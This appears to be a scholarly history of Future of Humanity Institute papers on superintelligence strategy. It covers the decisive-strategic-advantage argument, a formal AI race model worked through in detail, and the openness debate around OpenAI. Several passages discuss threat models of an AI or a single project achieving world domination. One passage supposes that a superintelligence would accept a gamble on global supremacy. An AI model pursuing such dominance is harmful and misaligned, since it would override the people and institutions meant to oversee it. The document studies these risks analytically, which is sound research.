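# Interdisciplinary journals as early outlets for superintelligence strategy, 2014 to 2022

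## The institute, the journals and the idea of decisive advantage

Superintelligence strategy is the study of how governments, companies and research groups might act as they approach superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every domain that matters. Much of it concerns power, including how large a lead the first developer might hold and whether competition would tempt developers to neglect safety. Scholars of international relations (IR), the political science of war, alliances and cooperation among states, have worked on similar problems since the first atomic bombs, but the early papers on superintelligence appeared mostly outside their leading journals. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, published their analyses of AI races, openness and existential risk largely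 in interdisciplinary journals. These journals have outside experts judge a paper before the editors accept it, but they take work from several disciplines and don't follow the norms of any single one. The best-known of these papers appeared in *Global Policy* and *AI and Society*.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a three-year grant from the philanthropist James Martin. He wanted generalists, and in Asterisk's magazine history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he recalls looking for people who could work where there is "not yet a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm". Anders Sandberg, one of the earliest hires, later wrote the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete, but it is the most detailed account there is.

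AI was at first one subject among several, and for some years the staff spent more time on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety, and a study group on advanced AI wrote papers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a formal model of an AI race. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, studied the making of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI.

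Political scientists came to FHI later. A $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, traces FHI's Governance of AI Program to that centre. Allan Dafoe joined FHI from Yale in 2017 to set up the programme. Its researchers included Jade Leung, then a doctoral student in international relations, and Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a report on China's AI capabilities. The programme grew into FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions imposed by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to.

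The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020, not long after the institute had grown to about 40 staff. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The institute was part of a philosophy faculty, which by Sandberg's account made it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from other disciplines. Its place in the faculty may also have affected where the work was published, though the evidence for that is thinner. Only three refereed journals appear in the footnotes to the history's section on AI governance: AI and Society, Global Policy and Nature Machine Intelligence. None of them is an IR journal, and the other works cited there are mostly reports and preprints. The footnotes are one member's selection rather than a full bibliography, but they give a fair picture of what an insider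 thought worth remembering.

### What makes an IR journal core

Scholars, not an official body, determine which IR journals are core through what they cite, what they assign to doctoral students and which publications they count when hiring. Nearly all would include International Organization, International Security and the Journal of Conflict Resolution, and most would also include World Politics and International Studies Quarterly. International Security is known for long articles built on historical cases, while the Journal of Conflict Resolution tends to publish work using statistics and formal models.

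Referees at all of them tend to expect a paper to add to an existing body of IR theory, for instance on deterrence or on why states arm against each other. They also tend to expect it to support its claim with historical cases or data, or at least with a model that other scholars can connect to cases and data. These are professional habits more than written rules, and editors make exceptions.

A paper about superintelligence has difficulty meeting the second expectation, since nobody has a case of it to study. This difficulty can be overstated, because nuclear strategists also wrote about a kind of war that had never taken place. The economist Thomas Schelling published game-theoretic work on bargaining and limited war in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in the 1950s. Unlike a writer on superintelligence in 2014, though, Schelling had a weapon that every reader agreed existed.

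### Two journals with wider doors

Global Policy, which Wiley publishes, began at the London School of Economics and now has its office at Durham University. Its *Editorial Statement* (2014) lists six subjects for the journal. The first is "globally relevant risks and collective action problems", meaning dangers that cross borders and that each country is tempted to leave to others. FHI's work on existential risk fits this subject well. The editors also distinguish some of the journal's subject matter from IR. They write that international agreement on matters such as child labour has little to do with "conventional international relations" and needs new research.

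The editors accept work mostly from economics, politics, law and international relations, but say they are open to many other disciplines. Research articles run to 8,000 words and are peer reviewed. Survey articles run to 4,000 words, and commentaries by policymakers to 1,500. Suggested survey topics don't include AI, but they do include nanotechnology, bioethics, outer space and nuclear non-proliferation, so speculative technology was plainly welcome. The intended readers work in governments, central banks, international organisations, companies, charities and universities, and a board of practitioners advises the editors. Research articles also carry a box headed "Policy Implications" near the abstract, with a few bullet points on how officials should act on the argument.

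The editors ask for evidence-based reasoning and a proper explanation of methods, but they do not ask authors to take a position in a debate within IR theory or to bring a dataset. They explicitly invite conceptual and theoretical innovation in *Editorial Statement & Background*, a shorter text on Global Policy's website. The journal still had support from IR scholars. Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry, two of the most prominent people in the field, both supplied praise for the 2014 booklet.

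Springer has published AI and Society since 1987. Its founding editor, Karamjit Gill, is an emeritus professor at the University of Brighton. The journal covers the social, cultural, ethical and philosophical aspects of information technology, and publishes position papers, debates and opinion columns as well as refereed papers. Its readers are more likely to design or criticise computer systems than to advise foreign ministries.

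An editorial from February 2016 shows the journal's range. Gill (2016), in *Artificial super intelligence*, begins with a Cambridge symposium on the loss of white-collar jobs, moves to Bostrom's warnings about existential risk, and then reports Geist's reply that AI might do its harm by making existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier, and so upsetting the balance between states. Gill himself is interested in what he calls symbiosis between people and machines. The papers he introduces deal with make-believe in virtual worlds, the interpretation of formal systems, and the chance that humanity lives inside a simulation. The race model, a short mathematical paper on AI developers cutting corners, appeared in the same volume and was, if anything, one of its more conventional items.

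### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage links FHI's strategic papers and comes from the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the book's definition, under which an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could end up deciding the future for everyone. He considers whether one project would obtain a decisive strategic advantage and, if so, whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to solve major coordination problems.

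The argument depends on the speed of the takeoff, which is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and on how much time separates the leading project from the next. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

Bostrom expects the takeoff to be fast or moderate because of a simple relation, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book:

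rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argues that recalcitrance will probably hold steady or fall around human level, while optimisation power rises, first because people invest more and then because the AI does more of the work itself. Past a point he calls the crossover, the system contributes most of its own improvement, and each gain adds to the effort behind the next.

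Speed matters so much because the same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Two imaginary projects might follow the same growth curve, one a year behind the other. If capability doubles every fifteen years, about the pace of the world economy when Bostrom wrote, the leader is about 5 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000.

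Bostrom looked to earlier technology races to estimate the size of that gap. He found that the leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead, as Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by about four months. With gaps like these, a takeoff of a few days would very probably be over before a second project began its own. A takeoff of several decades would give rivals plenty of time to copy, buy or steal what the leader had found. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the outcome depends on other factors, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether a government regulates or seizes the winner. Even a rival that starts its takeoff before the leader has finished may be far behind when it matters, because the leader is accelerating.

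These historical cases give a reasonable estimate of the gap but are much less useful for judging what a gap is worth. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it did not conquer the world. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a quick attack on Soviet cities might have been enough; another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom distinguishes having an advantage from being willing to use it, and argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use one. One reason is that a government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of global supremacy or destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

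### The objection from shared progress

Economists and AI researchers objected more to the argument's assumptions about innovation than to its logic. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". If he is right, a project that made a brilliant discovery in one module would still depend on everyone else's progress in the rest. Brundage also reports Grace's finding of surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly linked to its later rate of progress, which weakens the inference that more effort brings faster growth.

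Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the objection in economic terms in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies normally spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns more by selling or leasing its invention than by hiding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another member replied that the team would not need to match the whole economy if it could overpower armies or steal. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate such a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with robbing everyone else.

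The two sides disagreed mostly about the speed of takeoff, the subject of Bostrom's previous chapter. Christiano accepted that a very fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised the world, would produce a decisive advantage, but he thought such a jump unlikely.

The most direct reply, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), argued that the advantage did not require a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo granted that AI might arrive like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could then be enough. This is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the industrial pace, and nation-states with leads of about that size have dominated others before. A project could keep its lead partly by hoarding its discoveries, provided that leaks did not speed up as much as progress.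 If secrets also leak ten times faster, the lead erodes ten times faster too. The trailing projects might also join forces against the leader, though weaker states could in principle do the same to the strongest one and seldom manage it.

Kokotajlo soon criticized the essay himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he called one of its key arguments "importantly flawed" and recommended against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts. He also explained the flaw, restated the argument in an improved form and revised his overall view. The case for a decisive advantage is thus still strongest if takeoff is fast, as Bostrom assumed when he first made it. For slower takeoffs, it depends on how well secrets can be kept, and the historical record on that is mixed.

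### How the argument reached the journals

All of this took place in a book and on blogs. Sandberg cites no refereed article devoted to decisive strategic advantage in either of the two sections on AI in his history, and there seems never to have been one. Bostrom had published part of the argument in 2006, in a seven-page article on the singleton in Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations. That article explains what a singleton is, but the reasoning about takeoff speed and gaps between projects came eight years later, in the book.

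The argument reached refereed journals second-hand. Brundage's book review, which two anonymous reviewers refereed, appeared in the interdisciplinary journal Futures. It states the fifth chapter's claim in a sentence, presents the sceptics' views against it and concludes that the book "hardly settles the issue". The book had no refereed debate to join. Brundage notes that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

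Other work used decisive advantage as a premise. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the report version of the race model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that the first AI will be very powerful. Ord's study of the atomic bomb addressed the idea more directly, covering decisive strategic advantage along with secrecy and the control of dangerous technology. Kumar lists an April 2016 draft of the study as accepted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but Sandberg cites the study as a 2022 GovAI report.

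The pattern continued in *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 preprint in which Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this should fear a race, because a rival state that also believes it has reason to go to war before it loses. Their argument relies heavily on a premise that referees have rarely had the chance to examine.

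### The precedent of 2013

FHI's first paper in *Global Policy*, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", came out a year before *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom defined existential risk for readers outside philosophy and sorted it into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a future badly flawed from the start, and one that goes well for a time and is then ruined.

Bostrom's central argument is a calculation of expected value. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, then about 10¹⁶ people will live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An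 obvious objection is that the result depends on counting possible future people at full weight and on trusting the product of a very large number and a very small one. Bostrom acknowledged that other moral views would weigh the matter differently.

The paper's form mattered as much to later papers as its content. It was a long conceptual argument, with no dataset or historical case study, published in a refereed policy journal. AI was only one of the dangers it discussed. Its "Policy Implications" box drew advice from the philosophy and suggested that funding more analysis of existential risks might be the cheapest way to reduce them.

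Bostrom published in Global Policy again in 2014, with Shulman, on embryo selection, then in 2017 on openness and in 2019 on the "vulnerable world". FHI colleagues followed with a paper on layers of defence against extinction in 2020 and one on the governance of global catastrophic risks in 2022. Including his first paper there, that makes six in ten years, enough to call the journal a regular outlet for the group. This does not prove that the first paper helped the later ones get accepted, but by 2017 Bostrom was submitting to a journal that had already printed his definition of existential risk and his reasons for caring about it.

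## A formal model of an AI race in AI and Society, 2013 to 2016

In October 2013, FHI published "Racing to the precipice: a model of artificial intelligence development", by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Unlike Bostrom's first paper in *Global Policy*, published the same year, this eight-page paper is mostly algebra. It examines how much safety rival developers would give up to finish first, and whether knowing more about each other would make them more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. A version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016, and people who model AI races still start from it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it foundational in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

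### The rules of the race

Suppose that n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a single number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none at all) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is the difference between the two:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and from then on only that team's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

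The model assigns each team a random capability, drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ. The value of μ determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team that abandons all its precautions gains 1 point, while the largest possible difference in capability is 2 points if μ is 2 and 0.5 points if μ is 0.5.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a firm regards another firm's win as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster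 to a rival's success, but they leave it out of the model.

A winner with safety s therefore expects a payoff of s, and each loser expects (1 − e)s. A team gains the difference, es, by winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival.

### How much safety the teams give up

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others until no team gains by reducing it further. How much they reduce it depends on what information they have.

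Suppose to begin with that no team knows any capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but the authors thought it close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what people and money they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. All the teams are then in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the cut gains the team εes/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

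es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions once μ reaches en. Below that point, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2 choose a safety level of s = 1 and run no risk. Five such teams choose s = 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. The zero risk for two teams depends on the assumption that full precautions remove all danger, which no real developer could count on.

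Now let each team learn its own capability, x, but nothing about its rivals'. Bova and colleagues point out that the solution here is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the version of the concept for players who hold private information and weigh the odds of what others hold. Each team follows the same rule s(x). The authors assume that x − s(x) rises with x, because a team whose ability hurt its chances would throw some of that ability away. The most capable team then always wins, and a team of capability x wins with the probability that all n − 1 rivals fall below it, which is (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain from a small cut equal to its cost, as before, gives

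e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, again with a maximum of 1:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Weak teams take the biggest risks. With two teams and full enmity, the denominator is 2, so a team of capability 0.5 chooses a safety of only 0.25. If μ is 2, that team has a one in four chance of winning, and because its recklessness hurts it only when it wins, it has little reason to be careful. Stronger teams have to allow for this, so they cut their precautions too.

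The overall risk comes from averaging over the winner's capability. The best of n draws averages nμ/(n + 1), so when μ is below en − e + 1 the risk is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety half of that, so the risk is 1/3. For five teams, the winner's capability averages 5/3 and its safety a fifth of that, so the risk is 2/3. When μ is above en − e + 1, the most capable teams take full precautions and the risk falls to (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

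If every team knows every capability, all that matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s_top. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s_top − Δ, and that is then roughly the payoff it can expect from winning. By staying behind it can expect (1 − e)s_top. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

s_top − Δ = (1 − e)s_top, so s_top = Δ/e

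If its lead is less than e, the leader takes exactly this much care, because taking more would give the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of e or more, it takes full precautions. In a very close race, the winner takes almost no precautions.

The lead between the best two of n draws averages μ/(n + 1), so when μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is larger, some leads are bigger than the leader needs. The excess adds no safety, so the formula gains the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the average lead is 2/3, which by itself would give a risk of 1/3, the same as when teams know only their own capability. But in a quarter of such races the lead is above 1, and accounting for the excess adds 1/12, bringing the risk to 5/12.

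The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of knowing more "the curse of too much information". They treat it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that can come from spreading true information. In the two-team example, knowing more raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent. With five teams, it adds only about 7 percentage points. Going from two teams to five adds at least 25 points whatever the teams know, so the number of competitors matters much more in this example than the information they have, although the surprising result about information got more attention.

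Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 per cent when μ = 5. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. When capabilities are public, this effect disappears because having more teams makes a close finish more likely. At μ = 5, the risk then rises from about 10 to 22 per cent.

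### When openness is safer than secrecy

The bottom row of the table is an exception. Ignorance is still safest, but two teams that know everything run less risk than two teams that each know only their own capability. "Racing to the Precipice" notes that this can happen when μ and e are both low, but it explains only why secrecy is safer than openness when μ is high, meaning that capability matters a lot. In that case, a private race becomes dangerous only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, whereas a public race becomes dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, and the probability of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

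The two formulas for safety explain the reversal at low values of μ. In the public case, the leader divides its lead by e, so when e is small, even a modest lead is enough for nearly full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability divides that capability by en − e + 1, which is never below 1, so its safety can't exceed its capability, however friendly the teams are. In the example with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the public leader has an average lead of 1/6 and doubles it, for an average safety of 1/3. The private winner has an average capability of 1/3 and divides it by 1.5, for an average safety of 0.22. With two teams and e = 0.5, openness remains safer until μ reaches about 1.7.

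Risk can be high even when enmity is almost zero. Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.01, so that neither cares much which of them wins. The risk is 67 per cent if each knows only its own capability, compared with about 2 per cent if they know everything and zero if they know nothing. This happens because the equilibrium scores all lie between 0 and 0.005. Nearly any team could take the lead by giving up half a percentage point of safety, and even a slight preference for winning is enough to make that worthwhile.

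"Racing to the Precipice" recommends building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies and merging projects, summed up in the phrase "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". Lower enmity reduces risk in all three cases. But for these two teams in the private case, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.01 only lowers the risk from 83 per cent to 67, and nearly all the benefit of low enmity comes when the teams also show each other what they can do. The paper suggests encouraging teams to share information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and restricting it elsewhere. It adds that outsiders would probably have limited influence over this, and warns that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

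Their claim that private information is safer than public at full enmity (e = 1) also needs a small correction. It is true for μ above 1, but for μ up to 1 their own formulas give the same risk in both cases, 1 − μ/(n + 1). The risks are equal because a team's score at e = 1 works like a bid in a sealed-bid auction, and the safety it has left when it wins is the bidder's profit. A standard result of auction theory is that, under assumptions like these, the winner's average profit is the same whether it pays its own bid, which corresponds to the private race, or the runner-up's valuation, which corresponds to the public race. The risks differ only when a leader has a larger lead than it can turn into safety.

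### Testing the assumptions

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list possible refinements to their model: fuzzy information about capabilities, enmity that differs between teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a process that unfolds over time. They judge the simple model good enough for "useful insights", though some of those insights hold up better than others when the assumptions change.

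In the model, the top scorer is certain to win, so a leader with a lead of e can choose complete safety, knowing that no rival can overtake it by luck. Research is rarely that predictable, and Roussel and colleagues replace the certain winner with a logistic curve, in which a lead raises the chance of winning smoothly and a parameter σ sets how much uncertainty remains. Their two players are states that either pause, with complete safety, or race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win. For two equally capable states and a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas make it rational to stick to a mutual pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win when σ is 0.1, or about 0.8 times when σ is 0.2. Greater uncertainty about who would win thus makes restraint rational in more cases. This is at least in the spirit of the 2013 result, although that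 result concerned ignorance of a rival's strength rather than doubt about the outcome. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a later generalisation of the model by IR scholars, also lets the importance of a small lead vary.

Roussel and colleagues also note that, unlike the older model, theirs lets the harm of a catastrophe outweigh the value of a safe win. This difference is smaller than it looks, because only the relative size of the payoffs affects anyone's choices. A winner's advantage of W and a catastrophic loss of C amount to an enmity, e, of W/(1 + C) in the race model. For example, if a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, and the winner takes the whole prize, then e = 0.25. Their model is new in making states choose between racing and pausing. This creates coordination problems that a continuous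 choice of safety level doesn't, such as when two states would both rather pause but don't trust each other to do so.

The assumption of identical enmity also obscures whose enmity matters. In the public case, the e in Δ/e is the runner-up's, not the leader's, because the leader is choosing a level of safety that will keep the runner-up from overtaking. With a lead of 0.25, the leader can take full precautions if the runner-up's enmity is 0.25, but if it is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.25 without risking being overtaken. One hostile competitor close behind is enough to make a well-meaning leader reckless, so efforts to build trust would need to reach the second-place team most of all.

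Bova and colleagues note that a disaster also harms everyone equally in the model. They keep that assumption and use the model to test a windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. The promise makes losing less bad for a firm, which lowers the effective enmity in the race. Suppose the winner gives half the prize to certain causes, and the firms regard funding those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625. For two teams with μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster drops from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the clause would be hard to enforce, because a firm that had won a prize on this scale might be powerful enough to break its promise.

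The most problematic assumption behind the information result is that each team chooses its safety only once, so no team can watch a rival, respond to it or break an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as static for this reason and build a dynamic one. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is high, they hold back out of self-interest, and for dangers in between, either outcome is possible.

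Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide what they have built until they deploy it. Restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival finds out. The idea that teams would be safer not knowing comes from the race model, where secrecy leaves a team unsure of where it stands before it makes its only choice. Secrecy in the dynamic model conceals a breach, so the two results don't conflict. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes a similar point about the static race, in which questions of observability and coordination over time can't arise. AI companies can see and react to each other for years, so the dynamic model is usually more relevant to a government deciding whether they should disclose their progress, and the 2013 result is a poor reason to favour secrecy.

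If researchers in 2013 were safe partly because they didn't know how capable they were, that protection would not last, because teams learn how capable they are by making progress. A race that begins in general ignorance will tend to become one of the more dangerous cases, even if no team shares its secrets.

### From technical report to journal article

FHI issued the paper, by Armstrong and colleagues, as Technical Report 2013-1. Oxford's repository dates it to 1 October 2013 and lists its peer review status as "Reviewed (other)". This is weak evidence of outside scrutiny, because the label does not identify the reviewers and the repository received the report only in March 2024, weeks before FHI closed.

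The journal version went online on 1 August 2015, 22 months after the report. The delay may reflect slow refereeing or late submission. In December 2015, FHI's website still listed the paper by Armstrong and colleagues as forthcoming. The print version followed in May 2016 and takes up six pages of the journal's 31st volume.

The mathematics seems to have changed little. Bova and colleagues restate the article's payoffs and its results for public information, and these match the formulas in the 2013 report. Armstrong and colleagues added one sentence to the abstract, saying that the results point towards ways of developing AI more safely if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis". Later work on dynamic races has shown that this caution was sensible.

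The text around the mathematics changed more. Six of the report's seven references are to writing on advanced AI, and the other is on information hazards. The report cites no work on game theory or international relations, even though it describes an arms race and solves it with game theory. The article has 20 references, including new ones to Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, and Garrett Hardin, the ecologist known for the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it.

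The authors also added a comparison with other dangers, which Gill summarises in the issue's editorial. Game theorists who study climate change usually ask why people won't make a personal sacrifice for the general good. Nuclear powers, on this account, are not generally at direct risk from their own arsenals, whereas an AI may endanger the people who build it. The authors thought the closest parallel might be the accidental release of a pathogen, where a laboratory rushing to be first with a discovery could skimp on precautions. They added that the model might also suit some medical and food products.

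This comparison brings the paper closer to the concerns of IR than anything in the report. Political scientists have written at length about accidents with nuclear weapons, and some would have disputed that an arsenal poses so little danger to its owner. There is no evidence that referees asked for the comparison or the additional references. They may have, but authors often broaden a paper's framing on their own when they turn a report into an article.

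### The editorial and the rest of the issue

Gill gave the race model one paragraph in a seven-page editorial. Most of the paragraph stays close to the paper's abstract and the comparison with other risks, and it does not mention enmity or equilibrium. Gill describes the paper as a study of competition among AI teams "working on existential risk", which is slightly inaccurate because the teams in the model are trying to build AI and the risk is a by-product. Gill still conveys clearly enough the larger point that a competitive research culture can make disaster more likely.

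The phrase "research culture" shows that Gill saw the teams in the paper as groups of researchers. An international relations editor would probably have seen them as states or stand-ins for states. The editorial calls for policy measures and regulation to reduce existential risk, but it mentions governments as rivals only briefly, in the passage on Geist's worry about strategic balances.

The rest of the issue was wide-ranging even by the journal's standards, and a specialist in arms races would have had little reason to open it. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah wrote about how easily human judges make mistakes in the Turing test, in which a person has to decide whether they are conversing with a machine. Another contributor studied people who are physically present but absorbed in their phones. Other papers covered genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic for assessing students, what motivates universities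 to pass technology on to industry, the growth of a company that runs Finnish science parks, and the architecture of the Achaemenid Empire in ancient Persia.

### An earlier model in International Organization

International relations scholars had already built formal models of competition over military technology. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) presented one such model in *International Organization* 14 years before the FHI report. The *AI and Society* article does not cite Koubi's paper.

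Koubi starts by claiming that a major innovation in weapons can shift the distribution of power between states. The leading example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have made much of the Soviet nuclear force useless and left the United States dominant, which is close to what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage. Koubi uses spending figures to argue that such races are important. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military expenditure but some 80 per cent of its military research and development. Between 1981 and 1987 the American defence budget grew by 38 per cent, while its spending on research and development doubled from about $21 billion to $42 billion. Major powers had spent less than 1 per cent of their military budgets on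 research before the Second World War, and the share had since risen to between 11 and 13 per cent.

Both papers are about rivals racing for a technology that rewards whoever gets it first. For Koubi, the danger is that the other side might win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the possibility that the winner's own technology might ruin everyone, and made that risk depend on how hard the winner had raced. IR scholars might well have found this contribution interesting, but they would also have found the paper unusually bare. Koubi's article runs to 29 pages and opens with an actual weapons programme and decades of budget figures, while the paper on the race model has six pages and no historical case.

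The paper doesn't cite Koubi's work, but the authors may not have known of it, and it is not known whether they ever submitted the paper to an IR journal. A referee at *International Organization*, which had already published Koubi's model, would very likely have asked how the new model related to it, while a referee at *AI and Society* had no particular reason to ask.

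## Bostrom's analysis of openness in Global Policy, 2016 to 2017

In December 2015, a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in promised funding. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. The question of how much AI developers should tell each other had been abstract in the race model, but it now had practical consequences. Within five months Bostrom had written a paper on whether such openness would be good for the world, and it became his third article in *Global Policy*.

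### The argument over OpenAI

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs were probably safer than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence and said everyone would be able to use them. When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain those who aren't, and that many AIs would likewise restrain an occasional bad actor. He added that if a single, vastly more powerful AI went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

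The blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), six days after the announcement. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. If Dr. Good publishes her designs before she finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download and run them. The most careless person with enough hardware then sets the pace for everyone. Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he expected neither.

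Others wanted more openness. Lawrence (2015), in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, argued that open algorithms were only a first step. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander directly and hoped to turn public opinion against large, secret AI projects.

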